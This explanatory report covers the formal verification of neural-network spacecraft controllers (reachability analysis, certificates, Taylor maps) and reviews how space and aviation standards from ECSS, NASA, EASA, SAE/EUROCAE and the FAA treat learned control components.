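Formal verification covers every input in a chosen region, including inputs that no random trial would hit. The basic method carries the whole region through the network, one layer at a time. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons, a and b. Each neuron outputs zero if its sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise:

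a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
output = a − b

Suppose the output is a torque command that must never fall below −0.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so a does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The lower bound of −1 is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it combines a = 0, which needs both inputs to be 0, with b = 1, which needs x₁ to be 1.

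One remedy is to split the region. If x₁ is between 0 and 0.5, b is at most 0.5 and the output is at least −0.5. If x₁ is between 0.5 and 1, a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 1, so the output is again at least −0.5. Together, these bounds prove the requirement for every possible input. The true minimum is 0, and further splitting would bring the bound closer to it.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number, so that the calculation keeps track of the inputs that neurons share. Here a always equals x₁ + x₂, and b never exceeds 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. Subtracting one from the other gives

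output ≥ 0.5 x₁ + 1.5 x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

This proves the requirement without splitting. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) says that the best tools for checking networks in isolation combine the two remedies and process many subregions at once on graphics processors.

### Following the spacecraft as well

Engineers want to know which states the spacecraft can reach. A bound on torque alone would be of little use on InnoCube, because software already caps it. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands for all of them, and uses the equations of motion to find a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of these sets overlaps a forbidden region, a spacecraft that starts in the initial set cannot enter that region during the period covered, provided the equations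 are right.

The sets tend to grow too large. If a tool represents each set as an upright box, and the motion turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest box around it has twice the area. The next step starts from that larger box, including corners the spacecraft cannot reach. Ten such steps would increase the area about a thousandfold. The result is then often inconclusive, which does not mean that the controller is unsafe.

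An annual competition compares tools for this task. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The attitude control problem uses a network almost the size of InnoCube's. Both have three hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the competition network has 6 inputs instead of 39, so it has about 9,000 parameters instead of 11,000. Its designers trained it to imitate a conventional controller. The table shows the best results for this problem and two others.

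| System and network | Starting region | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating body, about 9,000 parameters | 0.01 wide in each of six states | Proof that it avoids one forbidden region for 3 s | 3–7 s |
| Quadrotor drone, about 9,000 parameters | 0.8 wide in position and velocity, level and not rotating | Proof that it reaches its target altitude within 5 s | 33 s to 58 min |
| Docking spacecraft, about 68,000 parameters | 36 m wide in position, velocities up to 0.28 m/s on each axis | No proof that it obeys a speed limit for 40 s | – |
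| The same docking spacecraft | As above, but velocities up to 0.14 m/s | Proof that it obeys the limit for 40 s | 7 s |

Three tools solved the attitude problem. The report is inconsistent about the fourth, immrax, listing a violation in the results table but a proof in the text. Akinwande and colleagues solved a version with time divided into 0.1-second steps. Their own tool took 3.5 seconds on one workstation with an ordinary graphics card.

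These times are short, but the attitude proof covers very little. Splitting a range of 1 in each of the six states into boxes of the same size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes. At 3.5 seconds each, one workstation would need about 110,000 years. Larger boxes would reduce this enormously, and the quadrotor result suggests that some systems allow them. The proof also covers only 30 control steps and does not show whether the body ever reaches its target attitude. InnoCube needed at least 44 one-second steps to settle its repeated turn.

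The docking problem is more like the learned control that has flown, because its designers trained the network by reinforcement learning. Another year has passed without any tool solving it, and all six that Akinwande and colleagues tried either gave no answer or could not handle it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance. The starting region may also contribute. In its nearest corner, about 99 metres from the target, the limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. The proof therefore fails if a tool overestimates the speed by 2 per cent. Halving the allowed starting velocity widens this margin considerably, and one tool then succeeded within seconds.

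How engineers train a network also affects how easily they can verify it. The competition includes two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. The designers trained one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states at once, to make it less sensitive to small changes. One tool, CORA, took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets.

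### Certificates for a whole region

Engineers can also look for a certificate, a function of the state that falls by at least a fixed amount in every control cycle until the spacecraft docks, and that is higher in every unsafe state than in any starting state. The certificate can be a neural network. A tool then checks a single cycle from every state in the region, instead of following the spacecraft step by step. If the check succeeds, the spacecraft will eventually dock without reaching an unsafe state.

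The docking network in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, or fewer than 600 parameters, and its certificate has two layers of 30. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that certificates can guarantee both docking and safety in this problem, whereas reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee. An American research programme described in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) worked with Stanford University on the same kind of proof, aiming to show that the spacecraft would dock from anywhere in a bounded region and never arrive above a safe speed. The programme's researchers consider this the state of the art, but acknowledge that it is limited to networks with few inputs and outputs and to fairly simple motion.

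A similar single-cycle check might show whether InnoCube's network keeps the satellite's rotation about its long axis below the limit of 20 degrees per second. Suppose a tool could prove that the network brakes whenever this rotation exceeds 15 degrees per second. Under the final torque limit, one cycle can add at most about 3.5 degrees per second, so the rotation could never pass about 18.5, leaving disturbances and the other axes aside. If the tool instead found a state above 15 degrees per second in which the network speeds up the rotation, engineers would know what to fix.

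### ESA's guidance and control networks

The European Space Agency (ESA) has studied small networks that combine guidance, which normally chooses a path, with control, which keeps the spacecraft on it. A guidance and control network converts the estimated state directly into actuator commands (*Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications*, 2022). *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) examines three of them, for a flight between planets, a landing on the asteroid Psyche and a drone race. Each has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and between 2,435 and 2,788 parameters, about a quarter as many as InnoCube's. The networks learned by imitation rather than trial and error. For the landing, the team calculated 300,000 fuel-optimal trajectories and trained the network to reproduce their commands.

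Origer and colleagues start from one simulated trajectory and calculate a polynomial, called a Taylor map, that describes how small changes at the start of the flight affect its end. Evaluating the polynomial replaces thousands of new simulations. Earlier work, such as *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018), calculated the state after a fixed time. That is awkward for a landing, because the spacecraft doesn't always reach a given altitude at the same time. The team therefore calculated the state when the spacecraft crosses a surface 1 kilometre above the asteroid.

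The team tested the network against a sample requirement. In at least 95 per cent of cases, the spacecraft had to be moving at no more than 15 metres per second at that altitude, with its initial mass varying by up to 5 per cent either way. The polynomial gave an average speed of about 10.5 metres per second and a spread of about 2. Assuming normally distributed velocities, the team found that 98 per cent of landings met the requirement.

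This estimate is careful, but it is not a proof. The theorem that shows where the polynomial is valid applies to an infinite series, but limited computer memory forced the team to stop at the eighth power. The limits also apply only to changes in one quantity at a time. The normal distribution is also a doubtful choice, because the mass varies only between a fixed minimum and maximum. If speed depended linearly on mass, the same average and spread would keep every landing below about 14 metres per second. Assuming a normal distribution would then have been cautious, but it might not be for another requirement.

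The team also checked the networks by simulation. For each quantity separately, it found a range in which 10,000 random changes caused no failure. By the 3/n rule, this puts the failure probability below about 3 in 10,000 within that range. The bound is somewhat optimistic if the team chose the widest range that produced no failures. It also doesn't cover an error in mass combined with an error in velocity. *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (2025) extends the polynomial method to a landing on comet 67P, with the surface 250 metres up.

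### The model behind the proof

A mathematical proof can be correct and still fail to describe the spacecraft. One example from the competition is a network that swings a pendulum into a target range. Three tools proved that it succeeds when each command stays constant until the next one, 0.05 seconds later. The same network fails in Immrax's model, where the command changes continuously, and in Akinwande and colleagues' version, which approximates the motion in steps. The mathematics was correct in every case, and only the treatment of time differed, since the network, the pendulum and the requirement were the same.

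For InnoCube, a proof based on the training simulator would have left out the real wheels' delays in responding to commands. Engineers could add these delays to the model if they knew about them, but the sets of possible states would then grow faster, making the proof harder to complete. The same applies to sensor errors, because a proof in which the network receives the true state does not cover a drifting gyroscope.

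The proof also applies to a particular network file, and software that converts or re-implements the network may round numbers differently. When Akinwande and colleagues converted networks for use in another tool, they checked that the outputs agreed to within 0.0001. A team relying on a proof in orbit would need to make a similar comparison with the code on the flight processor and add any remaining difference to the error that the proof allows for.

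Tests can then focus on the proof's assumptions, which is often easier than testing the network's whole behaviour. Engineers can measure how long a wheel takes to respond or how far a gyroscope drifts, both before launch and in orbit, and compare these measurements with the ranges in the model. If a wheel takes longer to respond than the model allows, the proof no longer applies to the spacecraft, and the monitor can switch control to the backup before the network makes an error.

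## What space and aviation standards ask of learned components

The standards that apply to a spacecraft partly determine how much of this testing and proof its team has to do. As of early December 2026, the main standards bodies in spaceflight and aviation have binding rules for software in general, guidance on machine learning, and several drafts, but no finished binding standard for reinforcement-learning networks that command actuators directly.

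### Why tracing code to requirements does not work

Conventional software assurance depends on tracing. Engineers break each vehicle requirement down into software requirements, then link every piece of code to the requirement it fulfils and the test that checks it. They use these links to find unimplemented requirements and code that serves no requirement. In a PD law, for example, an engineer can trace the gain k_d to a damping requirement and check its value with a formula.

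Standards for critical software also specify how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. One of the strictest measures in common use, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "cut the power if the satellite is spinning too fast and the monitor is armed", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

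Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) provides very little information about a neural network. The code that evaluates a network mostly multiplies and adds in a loop, and in many networks its only decision is whether a neuron's sum is negative. A network of InnoCube's size has 192 hidden neurons, so a single set of sensor readings would almost certainly produce both positive and negative sums and fully cover that decision. But the network's command depends on about 11,000 parameters, which MC/DC does not measure because coverage tools treat them as data.

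*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, lists the assumptions that machine learning breaks. Current certification assumes that people design software for other people to understand and audit, and that they can trace the source code to functional requirements. In a trained model, a machine produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace it directly to a function.

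### Operating domains, data and learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed learning assurance, which shifts scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. According to Aviation Today (2021), the agency saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform well enough on new operational data.

Developers start by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component has to work. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) borrows this concept from EASA and recommends checking whether the training and test data represent the domain. For an attitude controller, the domain would include ranges for the moment of inertia, rotation rate, temperature, wheel speed and sensor errors, as well as the number of working wheels.

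It is easy to cover each range separately but hard to cover the combinations. With 20 such quantities, setting each to its highest or lowest value gives more than a million combinations (2²⁰). The domain also contains only the quantities somebody thought of. InnoCube's simulator, for example, left out the wheels' delays and the jumps in their measured speed. A written domain might have helped, because the team could have shown it to the people who knew the wheels best.

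Data requirements need some adapting for reinforcement learning. ECSS recommends dividing data into training, validation and test sets, often 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and using the test set only once. A policy trained by trial and error has no fixed data set because it generates its own experience in a simulator, so the developers need evidence that the simulator represents the spacecraft. They can still keep some scenarios back for a final test, ideally from a second simulator or from flight records.

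The advice to test only once matters even when a simulator can supply endless new scenarios. Suppose a customer wants a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and accepts 3,000 successful trials as evidence. A network whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a team trains 14 such networks and tests each one on fresh scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is

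1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The team could then present a clean record that was due to luck. The customer can judge that record only if the team also reports the networks that failed.

ESA's *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report*, from a study on assuring machine learning in space, calls for evidence about the data, the trained model and the implemented model. The implemented model needs its own evidence because the version on the flight processor may differ from the trained one.

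### The European handbook and its criticality categories

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) brings together ESA, national agencies and industry associations. Its machine-learning handbook, published in November 2024, is guidance only. ECSS admits in the handbook that the existing software requirements suit deterministic control algorithms and cannot support the verification of machine learning for critical applications. For now, each project defines its own standards.

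The handbook covers attitude control as a possible use, but concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Its short passage on reinforcement learning explains the method but gives no specific tests for a trained policy. The handbook excludes learning on board. A firmer document may follow, since a chart by ECSS (2025) lists a standard for machine-learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, as new and "in production or planned". Meanwhile, the general software standard, which ECSS (2025) revised in April 2025, applies as far as each project decides when it tailors the requirements.

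The rigour a piece of software needs depends on its criticality category, from A (the most critical) to D. Engineers first establish the worst consequence of a failure. They then check for what ECSS calls a compensating provision, which is something else that could prevent that consequence, such as other software, hardware or an operating procedure.

| Worst consequence | Category with no compensating provision | Category with one | Category of software that provides it |
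|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B | A |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C | B |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D | C |
| Minor degradation of the mission | D | – | – |

A monitor with a backup controller can therefore lower the network's category by one, but it must meet the standard that would otherwise have applied to the network. The handbook excludes category A, so a network cannot be the only thing preventing a catastrophe.

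ECSS recommends at least a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for every system with a learned component. The suggested failure modes include software that doesn't perform a function, performs it wrongly or performs it at the wrong time. They also include input and output errors, such as a value outside its permitted range, the kind of error that destroyed the first Ariane 5. If a failure could end the mission or do worse, the team should consider how to limit it, for example with a safety cage. In ECSS's usage, a safety cage can include a backup controller as well as a cut-off.

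For category B, the advice is that the network and its cage should share as little power, memory and data wiring as possible. Developers should also record the inputs and outputs whenever the cage intervenes, and can penalise the network during training for approaching the cage's limits. The docking experiments by Hamilton and colleagues support using such a penalty, since their best method penalised unsafe behaviour.

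The handbook also recommends "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". Read strictly, this counts against the watchdog on the Air Force Research Laboratory's satellite, which relied on a statistical model fitted to simulated flights. The rule is sensible for a monitor that has to save the spacecraft, because a learned monitor may fail in the same situations as the network it checks. The rule is less persuasive for a monitor that only provides an early warning, if a conventional monitor backs it up.

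The handbook's lunar landing example shows a drawback of this caution. A learned model and a conventional algorithm both estimate the lander's height, and the conventional estimate gets more weight as the lander descends. ECSS assumes that the learned model is more precise, which is the reason for carrying it, so the lander would use that precision mainly at heights where it matters least. This may still be the right choice, because near the ground a rough estimate with known limits is safer than a precise one that is occasionally very wrong.

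### NASA's requirements and the US military's

NASA's general software requirements apply to a learned controller as they do to any other flight software, though its binding rules include no equivalent of the handbook. The main requirements are in NPR 7150.2D, issued in 2022, and a companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, covers software assurance and safety. Both bind NASA's own projects and contractors whose contracts include them.

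NPR 7150.2D classifies software by its role. Class A includes software for crewed spacecraft, and Class B includes software that an uncrewed spacecraft needs for its primary objectives. The project also uses a hazard analysis to decide whether the software is safety-critical. Safety-critical software must meet failure requirements that are close to what a spacecraft with a learned controller needs. No single software event may initiate an identified hazard. The software must also respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazardous event, detect accidental changes to its memory, and recover from them to a known safe state.

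The same document requires full MC/DC coverage for safety-critical components and limits the number of independent paths through their code, normally to 15. A network's code can meet both requirements even when its weights are badly wrong. Two less prominent requirements are more useful for learned components. Projects must write acceptance tests for any uploaded data that affect the software's behaviour, which would include a file of weights. They must also validate the simulations they use to qualify flight software, and for a learned controller these should include the simulator it was trained in.

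A separate document, NPR 8705.4A, defines mission risk classes. They run from Class A, for missions such as the James Webb Space Telescope where NASA accepts very little risk, to Class D, for cheaper missions where it accepts much more. The class depends on factors such as the mission's priority, cost, complexity and planned lifetime. NASA requires independent software verification for its largest projects and for medium-sized ones in risk classes A and B, while other projects get it only if headquarters selects them. The risk classes are separate from the software classes, so a Class D mission can carry Class B software.

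The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, directly considers how much control software has over hardware. Software that controls dangerous hardware goes in the highest control category if nothing could intervene in time to prevent an accident. If an independent safety mechanism has time to act, the software goes one category lower. This reduces the rigour the standard demands when the potential accident is "critical", but not when it is "catastrophic", so adding a monitor reduces the developer's obligations less than it does under the European scheme. The Space Force's data and AI plan for fiscal year 2025 covers governance, training and partnerships, and does not set requirements for flight software.

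### Aviation's drafts

Aviation regulators have written more about machine learning than space agencies have, although most of it is still in draft. EASA (2026) classifies AI by the role left to people. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under a person's oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A network that commands a spacecraft's reaction wheels every second would be Level 3 under this classification.

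EASA's concept papers are guidance on what developers should demonstrate. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. The next version, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. This version most closely matches the controllers that have flown in orbit, but it is still only a proposal.

A concept paper can still bind an individual applicant. EASA says in its AI roadmap that it already applies the papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules do not cover. The agency has also begun to write general rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on trustworthiness that respond to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning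 for later. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would bring this framework into the rules for each branch of aviation.

EASA wants evidence covering normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and a way to detect deteriorating performance in service. The effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how heavily people rely on the system. The agency also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. That warning applies even more to a satellite that is in contact for 12 minutes per pass.

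The joint process standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, has a narrower scope. The two bodies say its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It also applies only up to development assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, which corresponds to a "major" failure, so developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B.

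The committee presents this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, but there is also a statistical case for it. For large aeroplanes, regulators tolerate a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each could accumulate in a year. Regulators tolerate a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion hours, and the same fleet would need 10,000 years to show that.

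Restricting the standard to supervised learning is harder to defend. ESA's guidance and control networks learned to imitate optimal trajectories, so their training method would fit the standard's first issue. A developer could also train a policy by reinforcement learning, then use labelled examples to train a second network to imitate it. The copy might technically qualify even though it behaved almost exactly like the excluded original. Engineers could measure how closely the copy matched the original, but they would know no more about whether the original was safe.

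In August 2025 the committee drafting ED-324 was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, which sets a direction for policy but does not impose requirements. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. InnoCube's frozen network would count as learned. The FAA intends to start with low-risk uses and proceed gradually from there.

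ASTM International's F3269, a voluntary practice for aircraft, describes how to surround a complex function with a monitor, a switch and recovery functions that engineers can assure by conventional means. It does not address how the complex function learned, so it suits a network trained by reinforcement learning as well as any other, but it helps only where a safe recovery exists.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Covers direct control by a policy trained through reinforcement learning? | Approach to failure |
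|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS machine-learning handbook | Guidance | In principle, with little specific advice | FMEA and a safety cage; no category A |
| NASA NPR 7150.2D | Binding on NASA projects | Yes, as ordinary software | Safe states; no single software event may initiate a hazard |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Yes | Assurance in proportion to risk |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rule | No | Trustworthiness requirements for Levels 1 and 2 |
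| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft standard | No | Cannot be used above level C |
| FAA roadmap | Policy direction | No specific requirements | Start with low-risk uses |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary practice | Yes, however the function learned | Monitor and recovery function |

### One attitude controller on two routes

A hypothetical example makes the differences easier to see. A company builds a commercial imaging satellite with four reaction wheels and a planned life of five years. A neural network with frozen weights, trained by reinforcement learning, commands the wheels directly, and a conventional monitor can switch control to a PD law. ECSS standards apply if a European customer writes them into the contract, and NASA's standards apply if NASA buys the satellite on its usual terms.

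On the European route, the team begins with the FMEA. A wrong torque could spin the satellite until its panels lose the Sun and its battery runs flat, which would end the mission. This consequence is critical, so a network without a backup would be in category B. Once the monitor and the PD law are accepted as a compensating provision, they take category B and the network drops to category C.

The customer may dispute this, because the handbook's severity table lists "loss of mission" as critical and "loss of system" as catastrophic, and losing the satellite might count as both. Under the stricter reading, the network alone would be in category A, which the handbook excludes. With the backup, the network would be in B, and the monitor and PD law in A. The two sides need to settle this before they plan any tests.

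The team then documents the operating domain and shows that its simulator represents the satellite across that domain. It keeps enough records to reproduce the training and runs a final test on unused scenarios. It also tests the network outside the domain, on the flight processor, and with flipped bits in its weights, and shows that the cage works when the network malfunctions. After launch, it monitors how often the network approaches the cage's limits. Any new version first runs in shadow mode.

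The handbook sets no general pass mark, so the customer has to choose one. If the customer requires fewer than one failed turn in 1,000, 3,000 turns are needed to show this. At two minutes each, they amount to 100 hours of simulated flight, which a computer can finish quickly. In orbit, at 20 turns a day, they would take five months.

Under NASA's rules, the network is Class B because the satellite cannot take its pictures without attitude control. Adding a monitor does not lower the class, because the class depends on the software's role. The monitor may well count as safety-critical under the hazard analysis, since its purpose is to prevent a hazard. Full MC/DC is then a meaningful requirement, because engineers wrote the monitor's decision logic.

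The team can trace the network's requirements only as far as the weights file. It would have to persuade NASA's technical authorities (senior engineers and safety officials independent of the project's management) that tests of the whole network can replace the missing traceability. Because simulations must be validated, the authorities have good reason to ask about the training simulator. The rules don't require them to ask how the team designed the reward or chose the training ranges, although those choices determine much of what the network will do.

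| Evidence | European route | NASA route |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Network in category C, monitor and PD law in B | Class B; monitor probably safety-critical |
| Requirements | Operating domain and mission requirements | Tracing from requirements to code and tests |
| Training | Quality of the data or simulator, reproducible records | Validated simulator |
| Protection against failure | FMEA and safety cage | Hazard analysis and recovery to a safe state |
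| New weights after launch | Staged introduction, starting in shadow mode | Acceptance tests for the uploaded file |
| Who can refuse | The customer | NASA's project management and technical authorities |

Neither route would have added much work for a mission like InnoCube's. The InnoCube team had already done a failure analysis, measured the sensors, run the network on the satellite's processor and built an independent monitor. The largest gaps would have been a written operating domain, a final test on unseen scenarios and a demonstration that the monitor works in orbit.

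### Who can enforce a standard in orbit

An aviation authority must approve the design of a new type of airliner before an airline can fly passengers in it, and must also approve any significant changes the manufacturer makes later. This process, called type certification, gives aviation standards much of their force. Satellites have no equivalent process, and no authority inspects and approves a commercial satellite's attitude control software.

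Customers have the most direct influence, because they can write a standard into a contract and withhold payment if it isn't met. NASA and ESA exercise most of their power over industry this way. A company that builds satellites for its own use has no such customer. Launch providers also set requirements, but these mainly protect the rocket and its other payloads, so the providers' interest largely ends when the satellite separates.

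Licensing authorities consider how a mission could affect other people. In the United States, the FAA licenses the launch, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the satellite's radio and reviews the operator's plan for limiting debris. Under rules adopted in 2020, the FCC asks operators of low-orbit satellites to show a probability below 1 in 1,000 of colliding with a large object and at least a 90 per cent chance of disposing of each satellite successfully.

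These are limits on outcomes, and they can constrain a learned controller without mentioning it. Suppose that a satellite can be disposed of only if its attitude control still works, and that everything else needed for disposal has a 93 per cent chance of working. The attitude control system then needs a reliability of at least

0.90 / 0.93 ≈ 0.97

An operator using a network in that role would have to justify the figure, although the regulator might not examine the network itself. Keeping a working PD law in reserve would make the figure much easier to justify.

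Insurers can ask about a new controller, charge more to cover it, or exclude it from cover. But they set prices largely from past losses, and learned controllers have almost no record. Many small satellites in low orbit also fly without insurance against their own loss, so insurers do not influence the operators most likely to experiment.

International law does not set a standard for learned controllers either. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states must authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. The 1972 Liability Convention makes a state liable for damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit only if the state or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. Without an accepted standard, it would be difficult to establish what a careful operator should have done. A published standard could therefore influence a dispute even if it were not legally binding.

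### What companies do, and what critics say

Manufacturers have started to write their own rules. Thales Alenia Space (2025) compared ECSS standards with what machine learning needs, found gaps and proposed a method for managing the uncertainty that remains after testing. According to ECSS, Ariane Group has an internal standard that mostly defines terms and was writing another on how to build and certify learned algorithms. Its rules on data quality were well advanced, but those on certification still needed work. Airbus has a company-wide project on certifiable and trusted AI. These accounts describe methods and intentions, and outsiders cannot easily check how strictly the companies apply them.

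The examples under development also tend to be tasks with less control authority. ESA describes a machine-learning verification project meant to extend the handbook. The project's three test cases are detecting anomalies in telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth. Camera navigation can affect where a spacecraft goes, but none of the three is a policy that commands wheels or thrusters.

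Those who find such rules too strict can cite the limited scope of the aviation drafts. A developer cannot use the first issue of ARP6983 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, even if the policy is well tested and its failures would be harmless. Landon makes a broader complaint, remarking that autonomous agents in orbit may not need standards. This has some force for small experimental satellites, but the European categories already address much of it because they impose few requirements when a failure would do little damage.

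The opposite complaint is that the documents leave too much to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* bases its 2026 framework on EASA's objectives and notes that they come without regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. Two companies could define the same operating domain, test it with very different thoroughness and both report that they had met the objective. Prescribing detailed methods would reduce this freedom but might lock in techniques that researchers are still improving.

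A more serious weakness is that the aviation committee of SAE International and EUROCAE describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That works for a model whose errors all do similar harm, but it would be a poor test for the hypothetical imaging controller, which missed only 1 per cent of its pictures and occasionally set its satellite tumbling. A customer who specified only the share of good pictures would choose that network over the safer conventional controller, so the contract needs a separate and much lower limit for tumbles.
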